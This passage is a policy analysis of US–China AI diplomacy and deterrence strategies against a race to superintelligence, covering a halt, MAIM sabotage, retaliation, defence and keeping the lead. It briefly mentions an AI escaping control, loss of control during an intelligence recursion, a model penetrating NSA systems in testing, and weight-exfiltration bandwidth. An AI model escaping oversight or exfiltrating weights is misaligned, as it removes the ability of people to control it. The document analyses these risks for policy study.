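The US–China talks began in May 2026, when Trump visited Beijing and he and Xi agreed to a government dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). In September, after Xi visited Washington, the two governments announced the dialogue and a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents. Their statements, printed side by side in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost identical, except that the American one calls the technology "Super Intelligence", the Trump administration's name for all AI.

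The two leaders described the aim differently. Before the summit Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, while Xi called for AI to remain "always under human control" (Khaleej Times, *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*, 2026). In November Bessent said the two sides also expected to exchange methods for testing models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Taiwan's United Daily News gave 27 November as the date of the next round of talks (*中美人工智慧對話 登場*).

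EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that public statements do not say who will staff the channel or what happens after an alert. Huxiu's Chinese commentary *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026) says the main dispute is over who decides that an incident seriously threatens national security. It adds that China wants equal treatment and does not want Washington to set the threshold alone. The commentary also suggests that CNN's story about the Chinese ship and the false intelligence report prompted the agreement. The story appeared two days before the key talks, but neither government has linked it to the agreement.

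In a case like that one, an American official could use a channel to ask about the cargo before anyone boarded the ship, but this works only if someone answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The two militaries have since returned to regular contact. They held crisis-communication talks in Washington on 2 and 3 November 2026 and maritime safety talks in Shanghai later that month, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports a plan to sign a memorandum on crisis communications.

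The channel helps much less against a deliberate attacker. A government planning a surprise attack could use it to give false reassurance or to describe its own cyberattack as an accident involving a rogue model.

China's foreign ministry says the UN should be the main channel for governing AI, alongside talks with Washington, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). In November, China and the Netherlands issued a joint statement supporting international rules on military AI and a role for the UN, according to the Egyptian news site El Balad, citing the *South China Morning Post*. But China consistently rejects three-way talks with the United States and Russia on reducing nuclear arsenals, arguing that its own is much smaller than theirs. New START, the last treaty limiting the American and Russian arsenals, expired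 in February 2026 with nothing to replace it, according to Hilotin's *'No winners in nuclear war'* (2026).

### A taboo on the worst uses

Amodei wants an international taboo on the worst uses of powerful AI. He argues that large-scale surveillance, mass propaganda and some offensive uses of fully autonomous weapons should count as crimes against humanity. The term now covers acts such as murder and persecution when they form part of a widespread or systematic attack on civilians. Some uses of AI would therefore already qualify, but Amodei's proposal would make the uses he lists crimes in themselves.

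A taboo would do little to persuade a government that had already decided to ignore it. It might still affect that government's generals, engineers and suppliers, who could face arrest if they travelled or if the government fell. The International Criminal Court issued a warrant for Putin in March 2023, and he stayed away from a summit that August in South Africa, which is a member of the court. Mongolia, another member, did not arrest him when he visited a year later.

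The United States, China and Russia do not belong to the court, and the Shenzhen declaration suggests that their leaders are moving away from Amodei's idea. A taboo would also be hard to define, because every large government uses some propaganda and surveillance, and each would probably call its own legitimate and its rivals' criminal.

### An AI cartel

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in their chapter of Kreps and colleagues, explain why ordinary arms control fits AI badly. Nuclear weapons need unusual facilities that outsiders can recognise, but military and civilian AI often do the same things on the same computers, and AI is used throughout a country's economy. They call this combination a "dead zone" for arms control. To check that a data centre was designing medicines and not weapons, an inspector might have to see the model, the data and the customers' files, which would reveal the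 country's commercial and military secrets to a rival.

One proposal is to make military AI easier to recognise instead of limiting AI as such. The leading states and companies would form a cartel and agree on standards, such as requiring military systems to carry a verifiable watermark, run on distinct hardware or follow particular safety protocols. Companies might join because governments would pay more for approved products, help with the cost of compliance and shut non-members out of profitable markets.

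Rivals have cooperated to restrict dangerous technology before. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied, the United States, the Soviet Union and five other countries agreed on rules for nuclear exports. The rules made a bomb harder to get, but Pakistan still built one, with the help of centrifuge designs that A. Q. Khan had taken from the Netherlands.

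An attacker that ignored norms would have strong reason to pass its military AI off as civilian, and watermarks would not stop it. But if an army were found with an unmarked system, watermarks would make the breach clearer, because the owner could not claim that the rules were vague. Other members of the agreement could then cut off its access to chips, software and customers. This would badly hurt a small country or a company, but would do less harm to the United States or China.

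Recent export controls give some idea of the effect. New American restrictions have reportedly slowed the development of some Chinese models, and Chinese companies are turning to Chinese-made chips, according to News' *China warns against tech iron curtain of export controls* (2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Congress on 3 December that he believed smugglers were getting the company's chips into China. Beijing objects to a "technological iron curtain", so it would not accept a cartel designed to keep it out. But it has proposed its own export controls on Chinese AI tools capable of hacking, which suggests it might join a cartel that kept such tools from others.

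### Promising not to attack

Patell and Guest address the opposite problem, in which a state does not want to conquer anyone but cannot convince its rivals of this. They ask how the United States could show that it would not threaten other countries' survival even if AI made that easy. A promise alone is weak evidence because it is easy to make. The promise becomes more believable if the government would suffer for breaking it, which they call "tying hands", or if the government gives up the ability to break it, which they call a "foreclosure guarantee".

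They identify two difficulties. The first is that a cost large enough to restrain a government today may look trivial once that government is dominant. An aggressive government could pretend to be restrained until it had the advantage, then break its promise. The second is that governments change. In 1994 Russia promised to respect Ukraine's borders when Ukraine agreed to give up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory. Twenty years later a different Russian president, with a much stronger army, took Crimea.

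Practical options include diplomacy, writing respect for sovereignty into model specs (the documents that set out how a developer wants its model to behave), hardware that prevents AI from having certain capabilities, and changes to personnel rules and war powers. More speculative options include escrow and the automatic degradation of a capability. Model specs are probably the easiest to start with, but also the easiest to reverse, because a government could secretly train another copy without the restriction. Hardware limits would be harder to undo, but a rival would want to inspect the chips.

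Perfect trust may not be necessary. The declining state in the earlier example was sure to attack only if it thought the shift in power was more than about 64 per cent likely. Suppose a rival thinks each of three things is 90 per cent likely: that AI can give a decisive advantage, that the United States will get it first, and that the United States would then use it. The chance of all three is 73 per cent, so the rival attacks. If reassurance reduced the last figure to 75 per cent, the total would be 61 per cent, and peace would be possible. These numbers are only illustrative, but they support Patell and Guest's view that partial reassurance can be worth having.

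Missile defence offers a precedent. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty to leave their territory almost undefended against each other's missiles, so that neither could hope to survive a nuclear war it had started. Each side could use satellites to check compliance fairly well, because defences needed large radars that took years to build. The treaty lasted until 2002, when the United States withdrew after giving six months' notice.

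Restraint of this kind works only on a state willing to be bound, so it doesn't protect against an actor that intends to attack. It could, however, provide some evidence of that intent. If reassurance were easy for a peaceful government to offer and hard for an aggressive one, others would have reason to prepare when a government refused to offer any.

### A verified halt to superintelligence

A halt would be meant to prevent anyone from getting the advantage. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be safe. The next month, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned about superintelligence, drafted an international agreement. It would ban training any model using more than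 10^24 calculations, and require owners to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips and open it to monitoring.

The two limits fit together. An H100 does about 10^15 calculations a second at best and perhaps 4 × 10^14 in practice, so 16 of them would need:

10^24 / (16 × 4 × 10^14) ≈ 1.6 × 10^8 seconds

A cluster too small to need registering would take about five years to reach the training limit, so it could hardly break it. But 1,600 hidden chips, which would fit in an ordinary building, could reach it in 18 days. If a dangerous model needed 500 times as much training as the limit allows, the same hidden site would take 25 years. Inspectors could therefore miss a few small sites and still prevent the largest projects.

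Better methods would gradually undermine this. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance falls by roughly a factor of three each year. After six years at that rate, the 25-year project would take less than two weeks. MIRI's draft would also restrict research into better methods, but such research is much harder to monitor than a building full of chips. The agreement would also have to deal with existing powerful models, since a copy fits on a few hard drives.

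Chips are the best point of control because so few companies can make the most advanced ones. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the machines that print their finest features. A coalition that included the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the United States could cut off a country that refused to join. But the coalition might not stay united. The Dutch foreign minister said in November that export controls were for his country to decide, El Balad reports. He also opposed an American bill to tighten the rules on selling chip-making equipment to China.

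If a small state refused to join an agreement, the members could probably detect a large project from its electricity use and imports, and stop it by withholding chips. But sanctions can fail. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, tested a nuclear bomb in 2006, and has kept its weapons despite some of the harshest sanctions in the world.

If the United States or China refused a halt, other countries could not cut off its chip supply for long. They could still detect a race and respond with sanctions, sabotage or faster work on defences. A halt therefore requires both governments to want one, and Trump's remark about leaving AI where it is is no evidence that either does.

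## Proposed deterrents: sabotage, retaliation, defence and keeping the lead

If the leading states cannot agree to halt work on superintelligence, one of them could still try to stop another by force. Hendrycks and colleagues built a strategy around this threat in March 2025 and called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Under MAIM, a state that bid for AI dominance would have to expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeded. Hendrycks and colleagues think great powers would behave roughly this way anyway, and they want to make that behaviour more predictable.

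### How Mutual Assured AI Malfunction would work

The main trigger is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without human help. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, distinguish this from present-day research, in which AI assists people. A recursion would alarm rivals because its owner might soon be able to dominate them if it succeeded, and because the result might be uncontrollable if it went wrong. The risk of losing control would worry the owner's allies too.

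Rivals could respond in several ways, which form an escalation ladder from the least violent to the most:

1. Espionage, to find out how far the project has got.
2. Covert sabotage, for example by hackers or insiders who spoil a training run so that the model turns out worse.
3. Open cyberattacks on data centres or the power stations that supply them.
4. Physical attacks on data centres.
5. Wider hostilities that threaten things unrelated to AI.

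The threat can deter a rival only if the state making it can notice a recursion in time and stop it, and the rival believes that it would. Hendrycks and Khoja think stopping one is feasible for now. The largest data centres are too big and too hot to hide underground easily, most AI companies have lax security, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to tell each other which projects they would attack, and to build data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill few people. They also want inspections, so that no government attacks a data centre that is only running a chatbot. Under their proposal, governments would have to avoid protecting their AI projects too well, since a project that nobody could sabotage would look like a bid for dominance.

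### Seeing a breakthrough in time

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that governments would often misjudge a rival's progress. They can count chips and data centres, but a better algorithm may matter more and is much harder to spot. In January 2025 DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with R1, which it had developed for considerably less than American companies spend on their best models. Arnold also expects progress to come in sudden jumps and at many laboratories at once. A government could also use the spying that MAIM requires to steal secrets and speed up its own programme.

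Missing a real bid for dominance could be disastrous, and so could a false alarm. Arnold imagines American spies who see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud computing service and wrongly conclude that China is close to superintelligence. Such false alarms could easily outnumber correct ones. Suppose that spies assess 50 suspicious projects, only one of which is a real bid for dominance, and have a 95 per cent chance of judging each one correctly. They would probably catch the real one, but on average they would also raise two or three false alarms.

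Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor information makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, whether or not governments adopt MAIM, and that inspections would help. They add that in most forecasts a recursion takes months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave rivals time to react. A frightened government might attack without any doctrine, but a doctrine of sabotage means officials will have plans ready when a false alarm comes. It also gives the rival a strong reason to hide what it is doing.

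### Where to draw the line

In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis objects that a recursion is a poor red line because AI takes over research gradually. Events since then support him. METR attributed most of Anthropic's recent speed-up to AI, but mainly to AI that assisted people. A Chinese official would have struggled to tell from METR's report whether Anthropic had crossed the line, was about to, or was years away.

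Abecassis gives two further reasons. Developers cannot reliably predict what their own next model will be able to do, so a foreign government has little chance of predicting it. MAIM is also partly circular, because a state would need inspections to know when to attack but could get them only by threatening to attack. He suggests drawing the line much earlier, at the factories that make advanced chips or at large concentrations of computing power. Rivals could see these more easily, but enforcing such a line would delay much harmless AI.

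Hendrycks and Khoja argue that vague threats can still deter. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive it would have to be, yet nobody has blacked out the American power grid. Hendrycks and Khoja expect governments to clarify their limits through talks or, if talks fail, through small acts of sabotage that serve as warnings. But the grid is an easy case because both sides would recognise a national blackout, whereas they might disagree about what counts as a recursion even after one had started.

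### Whether sabotage would do more than delay

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, point out that a country can rebuild a data centre after an attack or move the training elsewhere. Developers also save copies of a model during training, so they can resume from the last good one. Abecassis notes that Stuxnet, the cyberweapon that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11 per cent of those it could have reached. A physical attack can even make the victim try harder. After Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, Saddam Hussein started a larger, secret programme to build a bomb.

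Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND argued in 2025 that the threat of sabotage alone gives a state little reason to abandon its AI project, because it would lose about as much by giving up the project as by having it sabotaged. A stronger deterrent would need a further penalty, such as attacks on targets unrelated to AI, but these would be much more likely to start a war.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM would be useful even against a state determined to carry on. The state would have to spend money and time protecting its project, and it would reveal its intentions by ignoring every warning. Delay may also be enough if the aim is to keep a rival from pulling ahead. If the leader is seven months ahead and sabotage slows its research by a third while the saboteur works at full speed, the lead disappears in 21 months. But the leader would probably retaliate in kind.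 Abecassis reports that American and Chinese players in tabletop exercises often sabotage each other's projects, which slows both countries without stopping either.

A state could also close the gap by stealing the leader's model. Wildeford and Delaney cite this as a reason to doubt that anyone will get far ahead. A reply posted under their article calls theft a kind of maiming attack, because it also reduces the difference in power. On that view, the most common form of MAIM might involve very little damage.

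### The comparison with nuclear weapons

Nuclear deterrence works because neither side can safely strike first. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr objects that MAIM depends on each side being ready to do so. He and his RAND colleagues had warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". A side that reached superintelligence before its rival acted might be able to block any attack, so a nervous government would want to strike early. Mazarr also doubts that either the United States or China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons.

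Wildeford and Delaney add that a state might be deterred from carrying out its threat. The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open the possibility of a nuclear response to a very damaging cyberattack, so Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war.

Hendrycks and Khoja say they compared MAIM with nuclear deterrence only to explain it. Sabotage is pre-emptive, so it does not require a surviving force to retaliate with, and it works even if nobody knows who did it. They compare sabotage to American action against Iran's nuclear programme, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to respond with. The United States held back even against China before it had the bomb. In 1963 American officials considered attacking China's nuclear facilities and asked Moscow whether it might cooperate. Moscow was not interested. In 1964 Lyndon Johnson decided against attacking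 alone, and China tested its first bomb that October.

They also describe the threat of sabotage as self-defence, arguing that a bid for total dominance can itself be an act of war. They expect norms to change as governments understand the stakes, but that has not happened yet. A rule that let any state bomb laboratories it found threatening would also be easy to abuse.

### The debate in 2026

Oscar Delaney later put numbers on the argument. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, published in December 2025, takes the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur, though he thinks Russia might have a stronger motive because it cannot compete in AI. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China would expect a lone American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless. If so, he gives a 60 per cent chance that China would delay American AI by at least six months through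 sabotage, and if that happened, a 60 per cent chance that Washington would back down rather than risk a world war. Together:

0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.25

Delaney's three figures are guesses. Raising each by ten percentage points would give a result of 39 per cent, and lowering each by ten would give 15 per cent. Even at 39 per cent, MAIM would be an unreliable way to prevent anyone from racing to superintelligence.

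RAND's researchers have moved towards defence. Mazarr proposes a "Resilient Equilibrium", in which the United States and China keep up with each other's progress in AI, make their societies harder to damage, and promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) similarly recommends that the United States concentrate on avoiding disaster on the way to AGI, whoever gets there first.

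Mazarr's plan relies on superintelligence arriving gradually and unevenly, so that no side can gain total dominance at a single moment. He wrote before METR's report, and a sudden acceleration would leave much less time to build defences. He accepts that his approach would be harder to sustain if one side believed a decisive threshold was near. Strengthening power grids and hospitals would still benefit a country if he is wrong about the pace, whereas bombing a data centre by mistake could start a war.

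### Retaliating without certainty

A threat to retaliate after an attack does not depend on forecasting a rival's AI, but the victim has to know whom to punish. Satellites detect missile launches, and laboratories can often trace nuclear material. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* warns that AI might help create untraceable weapons, such as sophisticated cyberattacks or diseases that spread long before anyone notices. Wildeford and Delaney suggest that AI could also imitate another country's code and communications.

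Attackers have tried to shift the blame for their attacks without AI. When Russian hackers disrupted the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea, they planted clues that pointed to North Korea. Researchers exposed the forgery within weeks, but the US government did not charge the Russian officers until 2020. Tracing a biological attack can take even longer. After someone posted anthrax to American politicians and journalists in 2001, the FBI spent years pursuing the wrong man. In 2008 it named a scientist at a US Army laboratory, who had just killed himself. A scientific panel later found that the laboratory evidence alone could not prove his guilt.

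An attacker does not have to be certain of punishment to be deterred. If the attack is worth 10 units to it and retaliation would do it 200 units of harm, a chance of retaliation above 5 per cent should be enough. But few governments would devastate a country they were only 60 per cent sure was responsible, and the attacker knows this. Milder punishments are easier to justify on weak evidence, but they deter only if the attacker thinks them very likely. If sanctions would do it 12 units of harm, the chance of facing them has to be above 83 per cent.

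An attacker can also keep every step too small to justify a serious response. One answer is to judge a campaign as a whole. NATO declared in 2021 that a series of cyberattacks might together amount to an armed attack, though it did not say how many. Another is to respond often enough that the attacker cannot count on getting away with it. Delaney observes that nobody knows exactly which Russian aircraft or drones a NATO country would shoot down, but that Russia would probably send more if it knew none would be shot down. In September 2025, NATO aircraft shot down several Russian drones over Poland.

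*AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends that the United States prepare for such cases with a detailed, mostly secret plan for officials and a shorter, vaguer public warning. Both would cover sabotage of American AI and the theft of models, with responses such as sanctions. Deciding on responses in advance would save time after an attack. It would help less against terrorists, whom states find much harder to deter, as the blog essay *We’re all going to die?* notes. States have little they can threaten when a group has no territory or wants to die for its cause.

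### Making attacks fail

Denial avoids many of these problems, because a defence can work even if nobody knows who is attacking. For nuclear forces, the difficulty is adapting quickly enough. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI*, a Los Alamos paper, says that even modest changes to a warhead typically take a decade. Changing how a country uses its existing weapons is much faster. Suppose an enemy has an independent 20 per cent chance of finding and sinking each missile submarine at sea. Keeping two submarines on patrol instead of one then cuts the chance of losing the whole force at sea from 20 per cent to 4 per cent. The second patrol costs money and wears out crews and hulls, but it does not require a new design.

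Some proposals aim to protect AI itself. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) wants the US president to designate AI as critical infrastructure. Only a few companies make the models that other industries depend on, so a flaw in one model could spread to software built with it in many sectors. Mazarr also wants AI companies to disperse and conceal parts of their computing systems, protect them against physical and cyber attack, and keep spare capacity.

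Defenders can also use the best AI to find weaknesses in their own networks before an enemy does. Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* quotes the head of the National Security Agency, General Joshua Rudd, as confirming that Anthropic's Mythos had broken into almost all of the agency's classified systems within hours. Such testing helps a government only if it repairs the weaknesses it finds.

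Preparation for epidemics has to start before an attack, because even a quickly developed vaccine may come too late. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international vaccine fund, aims to have vaccines ready 100 days after scientists identify a new threat. If cases doubled every five days and nobody intervened, one case would become about a million in that time. Other measures have to slow the disease until a vaccine is ready. If each infected person would otherwise infect three others, masks and cleaner indoor air that halved transmission would reduce this to 1.5, and the outbreak would still grow. If testing and isolation halved it again, to 0.75, the outbreak would shrink.

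A country can stockpile defences against known diseases. The United States keeps enough smallpox vaccine for its whole population, which makes smallpox a much less attractive weapon against it. An unknown disease requires a more flexible defence. The Los Alamos researchers mention a network of sites that could make medical countermeasures quickly, but they are unsure how well it would work, and they note that governments have been very reluctant to pay for protection against threats that may never appear.

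Stored vaccines, clean air, offline backups and staff who can run a power station by hand would all help against a hostile state, a terrorist group or an AI that had escaped control, and also after an accident. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argues that resilience could be a competitive advantage, since countries that cope well with AI accidents and misuse will keep more of AI's benefits. Most defensive measures do not threaten anyone, but a rival may see a large missile shield as preparation for a first strike.

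### Keeping the lead

Aschenbrenner and Amodei want democracies to deter aggression by staying ahead in AI. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei proposed that a coalition of democracies use better AI to gain military superiority, and offer to share the benefits of AI with countries that join. Aschenbrenner also sees a large lead as a safety margin, because a leader that is two years ahead can stop for six months to make sure its AI is under control, while one that is only two months ahead cannot.

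One part of the strategy is to deny rivals advanced chips. In October 2022 the United States banned the sale of the best AI chips to China, together with much of the equipment for making them. It tightened the rules a year later but has since allowed some sales. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power needed for a given result falls threefold each year. At that rate, a country with a fifth of the leader's computing power, and no way to get more, would take about a year and a half to match what the leader can do today, and a country with a tenth would take about two years. In practice China has stayed only months behind, probably because its developers also benefit from distillation, smuggled chips and good research.

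Controls also reduce the leader's sales and influence. CNAS (2025) recommended protecting the most advanced technology while promoting American AI abroad, so that other countries would not come to rely on a rival's. According to Persuasion, in June 2026 the US government used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5 models, and Anthropic had to disable both. Allies that think they could suddenly lose access have good reason to look for another supplier.

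A lead is also worth little if rivals can steal the model. A model's weights are the numbers that determine how it behaves, and anyone who has them and enough chips can run it. In 2024 RAND researchers defined five levels of security for weights. The highest level should stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states. Wildeford and Delaney thought in April 2025 that China could very likely steal a model if it wanted to.

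Limiting how fast data can leave the building is a fairly simple safeguard against theft. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. A thief could copy it in a little over two hours over a gigabit-per-second connection, but would need about three months at a megabit per second. The limit is easiest to apply to a secret model, because a model that serves millions of customers has to send out much more data. The limit would not stop an employee from carrying out a copy on a hard drive.

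Amodei would also give democratic governments powerful AI for their armed forces. He would forbid them to use it for mass surveillance or propaganda at home, and he wants strict oversight of fully autonomous weapons. Better AI would help a democracy defend itself or its allies, but most of the same tools would also help it attack, so its neighbours would have to judge its intentions.

These policies conflict with MAIM. Delaney notes that people who want MAIM to work should leave data centres exposed and stop short of the highest level of security, so that rivals can monitor them and, if necessary, attack, whereas people who want the United States to win should harden its data centres, spread training across many sites and threaten severe retaliation for sabotage. A government that tried to do both would probably end up with projects too well protected for rivals to feel safe and too exposed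 to survive an attack.

### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the case for racing to build superintelligence is self-defeating. It assumes that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive strategic advantage and that governments understand this. If so, China also understands that an American victory would leave it at Washington's mercy, and it has strong reason to attack before that happens. That reason would grow stronger as the United States came closer to winning. They add that a race would make it more likely that the winner lost control of its AI, or that a few people used the AI to take over the winner's own democracy.

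Export controls could provoke an attack in the same way, as the American oil embargo on Japan did in 1941. China has far more alternatives for chips than Japan had for oil, so the comparison is less alarming, but it would become closer if the controls became more effective.

Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence creates a "trust dilemma", in which each state would rather pause if it could be sure its rival would too. In the better-known prisoner's dilemma, each would race whatever the other did. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses a game-theory model to show that either dilemma can arise, depending on how much harm states expect from an uncontrolled superintelligence. The model assumes a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, based on surveys of experts.

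A simplified version, with the other numbers invented, shows how this works. Winning the race safely is worth 100, losing it is worth −100, and a mutual pause is worth 0. If one state races alone, there is a 15 per cent chance of a catastrophe that costs both states D. If both race, they cut corners and the chance rises to 25 per cent, but each is equally likely to win. The best choice is then:

| Cost of a catastrophe (D) | If the rival pauses | If the rival races |
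|---|---|---|
| Below 567 | Race | Race |
| 567 to 850 | Pause | Race |
| Above 850 | Pause | Pause |

The first row is a prisoner's dilemma and the second is a trust dilemma. In the third, a state would stop even if its rival carried on. If a two-sided race were even more dangerous, with a 40 per cent chance of catastrophe, then between 340 and 567 each state would race only if the other paused. This is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. Kluth, in *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, thinks the AI race already resembles Chicken.

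So the dispute between Aschenbrenner and Katzke and Futerman depends partly on what leaders believe about the danger. Trump's remark that whoever wins AI wins suggests he is in the first row, and his administration's plans make it harder for China to assume otherwise. Common Dreams points out that an executive order of November 2025 compared the task ahead to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. The order was about using AI for science, not conquest, but a worried Chinese government might pay more attention to the comparison than to the details.

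Aschenbrenner would reply that China may race whatever the United States does, and that coming second to a dictatorship would be worse than the risk of provoking one. This argument is serious if China is racing. But Rendall and colleagues point out that at most one side can win, and it might not be the United States. Some researchers also doubt that the race has a finish line. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* describes it as a marathon to put AI to use throughout the economy. If leaders saw it that way, a rival's latest model would be a much weaker reason for war.

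A government could keep some advantages of a lead without racing to build superintelligence. It could protect its models and restrict chip sales, then use the time it gained to test its AI and strengthen its defences. China might still feel threatened, but less than it would by an open race.

| Deterrent | Attacker it addresses | What it requires | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage (MAIM) | A state close to superintelligence | Good intelligence, a clear enough red line and a way to do lasting damage | A false alarm starts a war, or the project continues elsewhere |
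| Retaliation | A state with something to lose | Convincing evidence of who attacked, and the means and will to respond | The attacker hides its role or keeps each step small |
| Denial | Any attacker, including terrorists | Money and preparation years in advance | The attacker finds a gap, or improves faster than the defences |
| Export controls and secure weights | States and groups that need someone else's chips or models | Cooperation from allies and strict security at AI companies | Smuggling, theft or cheaper methods let the rival catch up |
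| Racing to stay ahead | A rival state that is slightly behind | A large lead and AI that its owner can control | The rival attacks first, or the owner loses control |
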